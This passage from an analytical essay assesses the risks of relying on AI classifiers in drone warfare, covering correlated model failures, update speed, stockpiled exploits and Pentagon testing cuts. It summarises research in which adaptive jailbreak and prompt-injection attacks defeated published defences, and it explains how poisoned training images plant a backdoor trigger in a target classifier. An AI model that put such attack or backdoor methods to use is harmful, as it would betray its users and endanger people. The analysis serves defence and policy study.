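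A vote among models cannot select a correct answer that none of them gives. *When Does Combining Language Models Help* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on competition mathematics, and all 67 failed on the same 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2 per cent. The correlations between pairs of models predicted that all of them would fail on only about 2 per cent. The estimate is rough because it rests on 17 problems, but a buyer who checks models only in pairs could miss much of the risk that they all fail together.

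A vote among models can also be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026), a vote of 15 models got 84.3 per cent of questions right, while the best model got 90.5 per cent. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model had the correct answer, but the models that were wrong tended to choose the same wrong option.

Adding more models doesn't remove this limit. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives the error rate of a majority vote among an unlimited number of models that each have accuracy *α*, when any two share a correlation *ρ* in their underlying tendency to err:

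Φ(Φ<sup>−1</sup>(1 − *α*)/√*ρ*)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If each model is right 90 per cent of the time and *ρ* is 0.5, the vote is still wrong about 3.5 per cent of the time. That is much lower than a single model's error rate of 10 per cent, but adding more models cannot reduce it further.

Choosing models for their differences reduces errors a little. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) estimated how similar two models were by measuring how well a file-compression program could compress their answers together, on the theory that similar models leave similar patterns in their text. Groups of five models selected for low similarity gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote than equally capable groups.

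These studies measured ordinary mistakes, with no enemy choosing the questions. But the results suggest that an enemy might start with questions one good model gets wrong, because the others are more likely to get them wrong too.

### Shared suppliers, data and base models

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* argues that different vendor labels give a buyer only weak evidence that products will fail independently, because companies train on overlapping public data, adapt the same base models and use the same tests. It cites research in which combining models improved reliability by less than half as much as would be expected if their failures were independent.

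Armed forces could easily buy weapons with the same kind of hidden similarity. Two contractors might adapt the same downloadable base model for different weapons, train it on images from the same satellites and pay the same firm to label them. If an enemy had poisoned those images, both contractors' models could learn the same mistake. Both contractors would also keep adjusting their products until they passed the military's acceptance test. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how testing makes each version more reliable but may leave the versions less diverse.

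Suppose a drone carries classifiers from three companies and accepts any answer that at least two of them give. If two of the companies started from the same base model and an exploit for that model works on both their products, the enemy can make the drone accept a wrong answer without fooling the third classifier.

A buyer could require suppliers to disclose their base models and data sources, then design attacks on each product and try them on the others. Updates can change the results, so the buyer would have to repeat the tests after every update. This would be expensive, and it conflicts with the military's reasons for buying shared systems such as Maven. The conflict is smaller for the common drone-control software that CSIS recommends, because drones can share maps, radios and controls while using different models to recognise targets.

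### What a mixed fleet gains

Even imperfect diversity can prevent a total loss. In the earlier example of 1,000 identical drones, the enemy had a 5 per cent chance of holding an exploit that disabled them all. Suppose the force instead divides the fleet equally between two models, and the enemy has an independent 5 per cent chance of finding an exploit for each. The chance of losing all 1,000 drones then depends on how likely an exploit for one model is to work on the other.

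| Fleet | Chance of losing every drone | Chance of losing exactly half | Average share of fleet lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 5% | 0% | 5% |
| Two models, no transfer | 0.25% | 9.5% | 5% |
| Two models, 20% chance of transfer | 2.2% | 7.6% | 6% |
| Two models, certain transfer | 9.75% | 0% | 9.75% |

If an exploit has a 20 per cent chance of transferring between systems, the mixed fleet is less than half as likely as a uniform one to lose everything. The benefit disappears at 50 per cent, because the enemy has two chances to find an exploit that may defeat the whole fleet.

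The mixed fleet is also more likely to lose at least half its drones. A force that could hold out with half would probably accept that risk, but one that needed 90 per cent would be safer with a single model, unless it bought enough spares of both models.

The table somewhat understates the benefit of diversity because it gives the enemy the same chance against each model at no extra cost. A real enemy would have to capture or copy two systems and search for exploits in both. If it could afford only one search, dividing the fleet would not give it a second chance to find an exploit. The defender also pays more, since it has two models to train, test and repair.

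### When the channels disagree

A mixed fleet can work even if its models disagree, but two classifiers on the same drone need a rule for handling disagreements, and a majority vote can't settle them. Knight and Leveson describe how engineers handled this in civilian systems. The Airbus A310 used two programs to control its flaps and slats, the movable surfaces on its wings. If their outputs differed by too much for too long, the system disconnected and the crew used backup procedures. On Swedish railways around Gothenburg, signals turned red if two programs gave different results.

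Those systems had a safe response to disagreement, but a weapon may not. Holding fire is usually safer when the object might be a bus, but it could be disastrous when the object might be an incoming missile. Eckhardt and Lee assumed that critical systems had no safe state to fall back on, so they counted even detected failures as failures.

The voting rule also affects which deception is easiest. Suppose a drone has three classifiers, and a trick has a 30 per cent chance of fooling each one independently. The enemy may want to hide a real tank or make the drone attack a false target.

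| The drone fires if | Chance of hiding a real tank | Chance of causing an attack on a false target |
|---|---|---|
| All three classifiers report a target | 66% | 3% |
| At least two report a target | 22% | 22% |
| At least one reports a target | 3% | 66% |

Requiring all three classifiers to agree before an attack protects civilians well, but it lets the enemy hide a tank by fooling any one of them. Letting any one classifier trigger an attack makes tanks harder to hide, but the enemy can then make civilians a target by fooling just one. If the three always react alike, both kinds of deception succeed 30 per cent of the time under every voting rule, the same rate as against a single classifier.

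The drone could also ask a person to decide when its classifiers disagree. Disagreement can reveal an attack that no single classifier would notice. But an enemy could overload the human reviewers with cheap objects that make the classifiers disagree, since the reviewers may have to examine every one. Agreement can also mislead reviewers, as it did when two Patriot batteries reported the same false missile in 2003.

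## Whether rapid software updates can keep up with deception

Diversity within a force can limit how much of it one exploit disables. Supporters of relying on autonomy also expect the damage to be brief, because an update can protect every drone against a deception that has worked on a few. Project Maven's overnight retraining for Ukraine is an encouraging precedent, but its team already knew what was wrong and was not facing deliberate deception.

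### The steps of an update

Suppose an enemy paints his tanks with a pattern that makes drones classify them as farm machinery. The force has to do six things before the pattern stops working:

1. Notice that the drones are missing tanks.
2. Recognise that the enemy is causing the misses, and not dust or a faulty lens.
3. Collect pictures of painted tanks and label them correctly.
4. Retrain the classifier on those pictures.
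5. Test that the new version recognises painted tanks and still does everything else well enough.
6. Distribute it to the drones that need it.

Computers can retrain a model quickly once they have pictures of the deception. Noticing the problem may take much longer, because a drone that mistakes a tank for a tractor simply reports a tractor. Someone has to discover the error another way, perhaps when tanks attack from a field that the drones had reported as safe.

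Deceivers also try to delay discovery. *The Future of Deception in War* (Ryan and Singer, 2025) summarises NATO doctrine that planners should reinforce what the enemy already believes and make sure his own sensors can confirm the false story. If they do this well, a routine second check will support the enemy's mistake.

Collecting examples of fakes for software to train on is difficult because someone first has to confirm that they are fakes, and the objects may be far behind enemy lines. Jamming makes this harder, because a drone that has lost its link can't send back pictures or receive an update until it returns.

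Retraining can even create a new vulnerability. If the enemy covers its dummy tanks with unusual nets and the force retrains its drones to classify anything under such nets as a dummy, the enemy can move the nets to its real tanks.

### Repair time and exposure

Repair time covers all six steps. Call it *R*, and let *S* be the time the enemy needs to find a new exploit after each fix. If he uses every exploit as soon as he finds it, the force is exposed for this share of the time:

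*R*/(*R* + *S*)

| Repair time | Enemy's search time after each fix | Share of time exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 30 days | 25% |
| 5 days | 30 days | 14% |
| 20 days, because nobody notices for a further 10 | 30 days | 40% |
| 10 days | 10 days | 50% |

Halving the repair time from 10 days to 5 cuts the exposure from a quarter to a seventh. Taking ten more days to notice the problem raises it to two-fifths, so a force with very fast programmers can still do badly if it is slow to detect problems.

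The formula assumes that the enemy waits for each fix before looking for another exploit. If he starts looking for the next as soon as he uses each exploit, a 30-day search and a 10-day repair leave the force exposed for 10 days in every 30. The exposure may be shorter, because an exploit found on the old software might fail on the new version.

An average can also understate the harm, because the enemy chooses when to attack. A force that is exposed for a quarter of the year could suffer more than a quarter of the possible harm if the enemy plans his offensive for the days when his exploit works. In a three-day war, a five-day repair would arrive too late. In the month-long "hellscape" plan for Taiwan, a 10-day repair would leave the autonomous craft exposed for the first third of the fighting, when reinforcements would be furthest away. Updates also don't address exploits that the enemy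 has not yet used.

### Adaptation in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has produced the best evidence about how quickly weapons and countermeasures change. Many of the most specific figures come from March 2024 testimony to Congress by Patt (2024), a fellow at the Hudson Institute, who credits them to Jack Watling of the British defence institute RUSI. He reported that a new weapon stayed at peak effectiveness for only about two weeks before countermeasures appeared, and that a radio lasted about three months before it needed reprogramming or replacing.

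The Excalibur, an American artillery shell that steers by GPS, is the most striking case. Patt reports that about 70 per cent of the shells hit their targets when Ukraine first used them, but only 6 per cent did six weeks later, after Russia had adapted its jamming. At those rates, the average number of shells needed per hit rose from between one and two to about 17.

A Washington Post report carried by the Sun Journal, based on confidential Ukrainian assessments, describes a slower decline. It says that the Excalibur shells' success rate fell below 10 per cent after "a period of months", and that Ukraine then abandoned them. The two accounts agree that accuracy collapsed, but the difference between six weeks and several months greatly affects how quickly a repair is needed. RUSI's *Jamming JDAM* discusses leaked American documents suggesting that jamming was also affecting guided bombs.

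According to Online.UA's *Russia's army adaptes to Western weapons on battlefield in Ukraine*, manufacturers wrote software patches to make some shells more resistant to GPS jamming, while weapons guided by lasers or terrain maps avoid the problem altogether. But a software update can't add a sensor that a shell lacks, so some fixes have to be made in a factory.

The strongest evidence for rapid updates is a comparison between Ukrainian drone units. Those with their own programmers were about 50 per cent effective, Patt told Congress, while those that depended on companies and longer supply chains struggled to reach 20 per cent. Some of this gap may have other causes, because a unit that can recruit programmers may also have better pilots and more money. But the gap is large, and faster updates are a plausible explanation, because a programmer at the front hears about a failure the same day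 and can try a fix on the next flight.

If the enemy needs two weeks to counter each new version, a unit that repairs its software in three days is, by a rough estimate, exposed 18 per cent of the time. A unit whose supplier takes three months is exposed about 87 per cent of the time. Patt says that planning, testing and delivering a new block of software for the F-35 fighter can take years, and that the Pentagon's security approval alone can take months or longer. Updates that slow would offer almost no protection against an enemy who adapts as fast as Russia did.

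Both sides have also changed their equipment repeatedly. Kirichenko (2025), in *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Battlefield Operations?*, describes how both armies responded to the jamming of radio-controlled drones by guiding drones through long fibre-optic cables, which jamming can't interrupt. By April 2025, when the article appeared, countermeasures against the cables were in development, and both sides were turning to AI guidance that could find a target without a link to the operator. AI guidance is thus partly a result of rapid adaptation, and it gives the enemy something new to adapt to.

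The enemy can also update its software. RUSI's *Iskander* discusses reports that Ukraine's Patriot batteries were intercepting fewer of Russia's Iskander ballistic missiles, possibly because new software let the missiles manoeuvre more near the end of their flight. If the reports are right, the batteries became less effective without any change to their own software.

Battlefield data can shorten the third step of an update, the collection of examples. Reuters reported in December 2024 that a Ukrainian system called OCHI had gathered two million hours of drone video. In January 2026 Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said that allies would be able to train their own models on the country's combat data. An ally could then train a model to recognise a Russian decoy before encountering one. Sharing the data can reduce design diversity, because models trained on the same video may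 learn the same mistakes. Russia also has its own archive. The analyst Samuel Bendett told Kirichenko that both sides were already using the war's data, particularly to plan how they use drones.

Most of this evidence concerns jamming, which deprives a weapon of a signal, rather than images designed to fool a classifier. When a shell misses by a hundred metres, its crew soon knows that something is wrong, but a classifier that overlooks a painted tank leaves no such visible sign. The Ukrainian figures may therefore make noticing a failure, the first step of an update, look easier than it would be against a good visual deception. They also come from a long war in which units could learn from one failure and try again the following week.

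### New attacks on repaired systems

KataGo's repairs failed against new attackers, and research on language models has found a similar result across a much wider range of defences. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) re-examined 12 published defences against two kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, a user gets a model to produce something its developer has forbidden. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material the model reads, such as an email, so that the model works against its own user.

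Most of the 12 defences had originally let through almost no attacks. When attackers adapted to each defence, none held up, and attacks on most of them succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time. Even one of the more resistant defences, a filter that screens inputs for hidden instructions, failed 71 per cent of the time. The study also included a public contest, in which more than 500 participants beat the defences in every scenario they tried, while a fixed set of older attacks beat none of them.

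Three of the defences resemble a military update, because their developers had trained the model on examples of known attacks. One let through 2 per cent of attacks from a standard collection, but 96 per cent once the attackers adapted. An army could easily get the same false reassurance if it photographed an enemy's decoys, retrained its classifier and tested the new version on more pictures of the same decoys. The test would show that those decoys no longer fool the classifier, but would give little indication of how it would handle new ones.

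A better update would include a search for new attacks during training. Nasr and colleagues note that in image classification only this approach has produced meaningful robustness, and only against the kinds of attack included in the search. As the KataGo experiments showed, the search takes a lot of computing power, and the defender would have to repeat much of it for each update.

The experiment has important limits as evidence about war. The defences protected language models, not weapons, and the researchers deliberately gave their attackers plenty of computing power. Many of the attackers also received feedback on how close each attempt came to succeeding. The researchers tested whether a defence could be beaten, not how hard it was to beat, so their success rates don't give a value for *S*, the enemy's search time, which determines how much protection an update provides. If the next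 exploit takes a year to find, a narrow fix could be enough. Nasr and colleagues also think filters are useful because they stop less sophisticated attackers.

### A faulty update can disable a whole fleet

A faulty update can make many systems fail at once, even without an enemy attack. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a small update to the software that protects its customers' Windows computers. The update was meant to help detect a technique that hackers had recently begun to use, but it crashed computers instead. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines failed, which disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks around the world.

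CrowdStrike's own investigation found that the new file referred to 21 pieces of information, but the program reading it supplied only 20, so the program tried to read memory it should not have touched. An automatic checker should have rejected the file, but it also had a fault. Earlier updates of the same type had worked, which made the company more confident in this one, and it sent the file to customers everywhere without first testing it on a small group.

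The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes. That did little for computers that had already crashed, because many could not start properly and someone had to repair each one by hand. A drone unit with the same problem would need a technician to reach every aircraft, possibly under fire.

Like CrowdStrike's customers, an army wants rapid updates so that its defences can keep up when attackers change their methods. But each update could also introduce a mistake. With a five-day repair time and a 30-day search time, a force sends out about 10 updates a year. If each has a 1 per cent chance of disabling the fleet, the chance of at least one such failure in a year is 1 − 0.99^10, or nearly 10 per cent.

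A force can reduce this risk by updating a few drones first. Suppose it tries each update on 10 of its 1,000 drones for a day, then on 100 for another day, and then on the rest. This raises the repair time from five days to seven and the exposure from 14 to 19 per cent, but an update that stops drones from starting disables 10 of them instead of 1,000. Two days of trials may not reveal a subtler fault, such as a classifier becoming worse at recognising ambulances because it was retrained on painted tanks.

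Testing for subtler faults takes longer. By the rule of thumb for test scores, the force needs about 3,000 trials without an error to be confident that the new version errs less than once in 1,000. At 300 trials a day, that takes 10 days. If the rest of the repair takes 5 days, the additional trials raise the exposure from a seventh to a third. Commanders in the middle of a battle would be under great pressure to skip these trials.

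Testing doesn't always slow updates this much. A test team can collect old exploits and realistic scenes in peacetime, then automatically run each new version through all of them, which might take only hours. However, simulated trials are only as reliable as the simulation, and the team has to be set up before the war starts.

### The Pentagon's policies on speed and testing

The Pentagon has put speed first. In his AI strategy of January 2026, Hegseth told the department to be able to use the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. The strategy also creates a board that can waive rules not required by law when they slow adoption. Hegseth judged that moving too slowly is more dangerous than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not quite do what its users intend.

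This deadline would get new models to the military faster, but it could also help an enemy. If a model is sold publicly, the enemy can start studying it on the day of release, and a 30-day search could give them an exploit by the day the military starts using the model. A special military version might behave differently enough to make the exploit fail, although attacks sometimes transfer between related models.

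A more cautious policy followed, taking effect on 8 September. According to Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, the instruction encourages the use of AI to write and modernise software but treats AI-written code as "unverified input", which must pass the same reviews and security tests as human-written code. A person must approve any AI-written change to a function that is critical for safety or security. The department's components must also check that an AI system performs well enough before they deploy it, and keep monitoring its performance afterwards.

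Several of these rules would help with an update. Software teams have to record which models, versions and important datasets they used to write or test their software, so after an attack they could find other programs that might share the same flaw. Continuous monitoring could reveal a sudden fall in performance, but it would miss a deception if the performance figures come from the same classifier that the enemy is fooling. The instruction also encourages the department to reuse software widely, which lets one fix protect many systems but also means a bad fix can damage all of them.

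*The DoD’s Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma* describes a future in which forces could reprogram weapons within hours. Those forces would need more testing capacity because they would have many more software versions to test. The Pentagon has instead reduced the office that oversees its most realistic tests.

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation is an independent Pentagon office that judges whether new weapons work under combat conditions. Congress created it in 1983 after scandals over weapons that failed in tests or in use. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered deep cuts to its staff. He argued that some of its work was redundant and that the office was slowing the delivery of good weapons to troops, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*. Former senior defence officials told the magazine that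 weapons might arrive sooner, but with less independent scrutiny.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) that the cuts had streamlined some processes but reduced the test office's capacity for oversight. The remaining staff told auditors that they had more programmes to follow, or programmes outside their expertise, and that weapons with undocumented faults were more likely to reach troops. The end of a support contract also disrupted their access to test data for about two months, much longer than the two weeks in which a countermeasure can appear.

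According to auditors' figures in a letter published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), the oversight office's authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30, while the number of programmes it oversaw fell from 265 to 173. The number of programmes per civilian post therefore rose from about two to nearly six. This ratio is crude because the office also has military staff and some of its civilians are administrators. Critics of the cuts wrote the letter, but GAO supports its main point about lost capacity.

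Weapons that the Pentagon wants quickly may get the least oversight. According to the letter, only 15 of roughly 110 projects on one fast-track route were on the office's oversight list in February 2026. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) notes that Congress had given the office $10.6 million in 2024 specifically to oversee more of them. Staff told GAO that the armed services might use this route to avoid some tests.

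The 2027 budget request would go further, cutting operational testing by two-thirds, from $336.1 million in fiscal year 2026 to $112.4 million, according to the Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026). The request for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group alone is about 480 times the testing request. Congress may not agree to the cut. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that a Senate bill would give the operational testing office more work, including testing autonomous weapons against enemies who adapt. The Senate's defence spending bill for 2027 (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026) was still a committee draft in mid-November.

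The office oversees tests and does not write or install updates, so a smaller budget won't slow every repair. The armed services and manufacturers also have their own testers. The greater risk is that a service in a hurry will judge its own fix, with few outsiders able to object. According to the letter from Congress, the Pentagon has not adopted 13 earlier GAO recommendations on testing. GAO auditors had found that the policies for most weapons spending largely failed to bring testers in early. Involving testers early is one of the better ways to speed up testing without doing less of it.

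The public also has less information than before. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the test office has removed all its public reports from its website. *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) describes experts' requests for openness after the Pentagon renamed its AI office in November. Some secrecy is sensible, because an enemy could use published repair times to estimate how long an exploit is likely to last. But Congress can't judge whether updates are fast enough to justify strategic reliance unless it sees repair times measured in realistic exercises.

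## Exploits kept secret until war begins

An enemy who discovers in peacetime how to fool a force's drones can keep the exploit secret, and the force won't know what to repair until he uses it. He can save it for the day of a war when he most needs the drones to fail. But if he waits, somebody may remove the flaw before he has gained anything from it.

### When to use an exploit that may work only once

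Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, modelled this choice for flaws in computer software. Their attacker weighs three things:

- The stakes, *s*, are what he could gain by using the exploit now. He knows this year's stakes and how often larger ones come up, but not when they will.
- Persistence, *P*, is the chance that an exploit he leaves unused this year will still work next year.
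- Stealth, *S*, is the chance that an exploit he does use this year will still work next year.

An exploit that everyone has seen can still have some stealth in this sense if its victims are slow to repair their systems.

The attacker's best policy is to set a threshold, *T*, and use the exploit whenever the stakes reach it. With a low threshold he uses it often for small gains, and with a high one he may lose it before a big chance arrives. Let *G*(*T*) be his average gain when he uses it, and let *w* be the value today of a gain of 1 next year. The exploit is then worth

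*V* = Pr(*s* ≥ *T*) *G*(*T*) / [1 − *wP* + Pr(*s* ≥ *T*) *w*(*P* − *S*)]

and the best threshold is the one that makes *V* largest.

In one of Axelrod and Iliev's cases, each year's stakes are equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 6, persistence is 0.8, stealth is 0.4 and *w* is 0.9. With a threshold of 3, the attacker uses the exploit only when the stakes are at least 3, which happens in two years out of three, and gains 4.5 on average. The exploit is then worth (2/3 × 4.5) / (0.28 + 0.24), or 5.77, the most any threshold gives. It would be worth 5.47 if the attacker used it every year, and only 2.94 if the attacker waited for a 6.

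Higher persistence raises the best threshold because the exploit is more likely to still work if the attacker waits. Higher stealth lowers it because the attacker is more likely to be able to use the exploit again. The threshold also rises when the attacker has little to gain in most years but a great deal in a few, which is roughly the pattern of peace and war.

Axelrod and Iliev warn that a country shouldn't judge its vulnerability by the attacks it sees when little is at stake. Suppose a force thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that an enemy holds an exploit for its drones. The drones then perform well in a minor conflict, where an enemy with an exploit would have had only a one-in-ten chance of using it. The force should lower its estimate only to about 28 per cent. Good performance in a minor conflict is therefore weak evidence that a system will survive a major war.

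### How long secret flaws last

It is hard to measure how long exploits stay secret because the people who hold them rarely publish them. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon, 2017) analyses 207 exploits dating from 2002 to 2016, using data that the research organisation RAND obtained from a private group that finds software flaws. The exploits lasted 6.9 years on average before the flaws behind them became public. A quarter lasted less than 1.51 years and a quarter more than 9.53. Outsiders independently found and disclosed 5.7 per cent of the flaws the group was holding in a typical year, and 40 per cent over the full 14 years.

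If the risk of losing an exploit is steady, an average life of 6.9 years means about an 87 per cent chance of surviving any one year, which is high enough to make waiting worthwhile. Suppose a major war has a 5 per cent chance of breaking out each year and would raise the stakes from their usual 1 to 100. With persistence of 0.87, stealth of 0.2 and *w* still at 0.9, an exploit saved for the war is worth about 20, compared with about 7 for one used at every opportunity.

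An attack that depends on several flaws is harder to keep for later use. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, exploited four undisclosed flaws. If each had an 87 per cent chance of remaining usable for a year, the chance that all four would is only about 57 per cent. Axelrod and Iliev think this gave the attackers a reason to use the worm quickly. Its designers had also hidden it well enough to escape detection for 17 months.

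Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that RAND's collection of flaws is small and may be unusual, and that RAND measured only how often flaws became public. Its figures would therefore miss any flaw that a rival intelligence agency also found and kept secret. The data also end in 2016, before AI models could search code for flaws. More searching should shorten the time each flaw stays secret and, by Axelrod and Iliev's reasoning, lead its holders to use it sooner.

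Lifetimes also vary with the product. Tierney, Wilson and colleagues estimated in *Quantifying Vulnerability Lifespans for U.S. Marine Corps Joint Cyber Weapons* that flaws in the software that runs business networks lasted 1,115 days on average, about three years. Phone makers issued minor updates every 20 days on average, and makers of industrial control systems every 178 days. Because exploits expire, a stockpile needs constant replacement. The same report estimates that keeping at least five cyber weapons working would cost roughly $125 million to $375 million over five years, or $5 million to $15 million per weapon per year.

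Nobody appears to have published comparable figures for military classifiers. Exploits against them could last longer than software flaws because few outsiders can examine a secret military model and report its flaws. A flaw may also survive retraining if the new version learns from mostly the same images. The flaws in KataGo went unnoticed through years of heavy public use, even though anyone could download the program.

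On the other hand, retraining changes a model's internal numbers, so it may break a carefully calculated exploit even if the defender never knew about it. Suppose the force updates its classifier every month and each update has a 10 per cent chance of breaking the exploit. The exploit then has a 28 per cent chance of lasting a year (0.9^12), below the roughly 35 per cent needed to make saving it worthwhile in the war example. The enemy would do better to use it straight away, or to keep a captured drone and a team of programmers and look for a new exploit when war seems close. With only one such update a year, the exploit would have a 90 per cent chance of surviving, and saving it would make sense.

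This is an advantage of frequent updates that repair times don't measure. They can remove exploits that nobody on the defending side has discovered.

### Faults planted in advance

An enemy can also create a reserve exploit instead of finding one. Suppose he gets a few hundred altered pictures into a contractor's training data. Each shows a tank with a small yellow square on its side and is labelled "tractor". The classifier learns to recognise ordinary tanks, but also learns that a yellow square means "tractor". It passes its tests because no test picture contains the square. When war begins, the enemy paints yellow squares on his tanks so that the classifier will label them as tractors.

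Engineers call a hidden rule like this a backdoor, and the mark that activates it a trigger. Planting a backdoor has some advantages over discovering an exploit. The enemy can choose a trigger that is easy to paint and to see from the air. The backdoor may also survive monthly retraining, because a new model trained on the same altered pictures can learn the same rule.

An attacker who plants a backdoor has to reach the training data years before he needs the result, and he may never learn whether the contractor used his pictures. A contractor who changes suppliers or checks the labels could remove the backdoor without noticing it. Defenders can also look for triggers. According to Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive*, the American intelligence agencies' research arm has a programme called TrojAI for detecting backdoors.

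### Radar foil over Hamburg

Window, the British name for strips of metal foil dropped to confuse radar, is the best-known weapon that both sides of a war held back. Foil cut to half a radar's wavelength reflects its signal strongly, so a bomber crew can fill an enemy's screen with false aircraft by throwing out bundles of it.

O'Dell's *To What Extent Did Royal Air Force Employment of Electronic Warfare Contribute* describes how Britain knew of the principle behind Window for several years but feared that Germany would copy it and blind British radar. Germany had discovered it too and held back for similar reasons. When Hermann Göring, the head of the German air force, saw the results of trials in 1942, he was so alarmed that he banned further experiments, including work on countermeasures, in case the secret reached Britain. The British meanwhile modified their radars to limit the effect,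 and Churchill then approved the use of Window from July 1943.

In the early hours of 25 July, 746 bombers on their way to Hamburg dropped 92 million strips of foil, which produced as many radar echoes as about 11,000 aircraft. German searchlights wandered across the sky, and controllers on the ground could not direct their fighters. The RAF lost 1.5 per cent of its bombers, compared with 7.2 per cent in a raid on the same city a year earlier in similar weather. Science Museum Group's *Packet containing sheets of uncut radar-jamming foil ("window")* quotes the historian Alfred Price's estimate that the foil saved at least 35 aircraft that night. The week's bombing killed about 40,000 people in the city.

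The advantage began to shrink at once. In three more raids on Hamburg within ten days, losses rose to 2.2, 3.6 and 4.1 per cent. German controllers stopped guiding each fighter to a single bomber and began broadcasting a running commentary on the whole formation. The clouds of foil helped to reveal the formation's route. On the night of 17 August, a little over three weeks after the first use, fighters using the new tactics helped to inflict losses of 7 per cent. By early 1944 most German night fighters carried a radar that the foil did not affect.

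Window still had some value because it kept confusing the ground radars that aimed guns and searchlights. When strong winds scattered the foil one night in March 1944, radar-guided guns shot down 50 of the 72 bombers lost. In Axelrod and Iliev's terms, Window's stealth was well above zero even though the Germans knew what it was.

The episode confirms that armed forces will withhold a powerful exploit for years, even while losing aircraft to the radars it would defeat. But Britain's fear that Germany would copy the exploit explains the delay better than fear that Germany would fix its radars, and the model leaves out copying. The same fear could restrain an enemy with an exploit for American drones if its own classifiers have similar flaws, since it would want to repair them first, as Britain did. Göring's ban is a warning to defenders because, in protecting the secret, he also stopped Germany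 from preparing for an attack that used it.

### Torpedoes that failed without an enemy

A weapon's failure at the start of a war can look like the result of a secret exploit even when its owner is entirely to blame. In December 1941, according to Invention & Technology's *Hit Or Miss*, the American submarine Sargo fired 13 torpedoes and hit nothing. Other submarines did nearly as badly.

*Torpedoes*, a chapter of the US Navy's official ordnance history, traces one of the main causes of the Mark 14 torpedo's failures to its depth control. The torpedo ran about 10 feet deeper than the crew had set it, and often passed under its target, because the water pressure at the depth control differed from the pressure at the torpedo's true depth. The instrument that recorded depth during tests had the same problem, so the tests didn't reveal the error.

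The Navy had other chances to notice. It sometimes fired torpedoes through nets to check their depth, but when the nets and the depth recorder gave different readings, it trusted the recorder. Test torpedoes carried practice heads that became less realistic as the Navy put heavier explosives in the real warheads. During exercises, crews set torpedoes to pass beneath the target ship to avoid damaging it, and nobody measured how far beneath they passed. In 1938, half the torpedoes in one destroyer exercise malfunctioned, and some came up covered in mud from the seabed 90 feet down. The officer sent to investigate put more weight on signs of poor maintenance and rough handling.

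The Navy told the fleet about the 10-foot error on 1 August 1942, nearly eight months into the war. Once crews corrected for it, they discovered that torpedoes that hit a ship did not always explode.

No enemy had caused or exploited any of this. A force whose drones failed in the first week of a war would face the same uncertainty, and might spend time looking for sabotage when the fault was its own, or miss real sabotage while checking for faults. The depth recorder is also a warning about peacetime tests. If a model is tested on pictures it labeled itself, its errors will stay hidden in much the same way.

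### Why dependence can invite a first strike

In *Digitally-Enabled Warfare* (2016), written for the Washington think tank CNAS, the political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider argues that dependence on a vulnerable technology can make war more likely. She calls this the capability/vulnerability paradox. A digitally enabled force uses networks to fight better but can fight without them, whereas a digitally dependent force is more powerful while its networks work but has lost the ability to fight any other way.

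One of her examples is the SA-3 air-defence missile. Its makers advertised a 50 per cent chance of a kill with the old analogue radar, and 72 to 99 per cent with a digital upgrade. The upgrade also gives an attacker software and network links to interfere with. Operators of the upgraded system need less training, so they may no longer be able to recognise a deception and override it.

Dependence gives both sides a reason to move first in a crisis. The weaker side may believe it can win only by disabling the other's networks before the fighting starts. The stronger side knows this, and may attack while its own systems still work to destroy the weaker side's means of disabling them. Schneider compares this to Japan's dependence on imported oil in 1941, when an American embargo threatened to immobilise the Japanese navy and contributed to Japan's decision to attack Pearl Harbor.

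Holding an exploit in reserve can put a state under time pressure. Suppose a weaker state is fighting a force that relies on drones, and has a 70 per cent chance of winning if its exploit works and a 20 per cent chance if it doesn't. It is 60 per cent confident that the exploit will work, so its overall chance of winning is 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 20, or 50 per cent. If each monthly software update has a 10 per cent chance of breaking the exploit, six months of negotiation would lower the overall chance of winning to about 36 per cent. Frequent updates weaken the state's position over time, but in a crisis they give it a reason to attack before the next one.

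Secrecy can prevent a settlement even without a deadline. Suppose the two states dispute territory worth 100 to each, and each would lose 10 in value from a war, whoever won. The drone-owning state doesn't know about the exploit and puts its chance of winning at 80 per cent, so it expects 80 − 10 = 70 from fighting. The weaker state knows the exploit raises its own chance to 50 per cent, so it expects 50 − 10 = 40. Together they expect 110 from territory worth 100, so no division will satisfy both. Without the exploit, they would expect 70 and 10, which leaves 20 to bargain over.

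The weaker state could try to correct its opponent's confidence by revealing an exploit, but this would show the opponent what to repair. Nuclear missiles, by contrast, remain just as dangerous after a state displays them. The weaker state could make a vague threat instead, but a state with no exploit could make the same one. It could also reveal one exploit to make its claim to have others believable, which requires having several.

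Axelrod and Iliev's closest example of such a demonstration is economic. In September 2010 China cut off exports of rare earths, minerals needed for electronics, while Japan was holding the captain of a Chinese fishing boat. Japan released him within three days. Importing countries then invested in mines elsewhere, and Axelrod and Iliev concluded that China had wasted its leverage on a minor dispute. That judgement now looks too strong. Victims who know about a dependence do not always end it, and in 2025 China still had enough of the market to use rare-earth controls as leverage against the United States.

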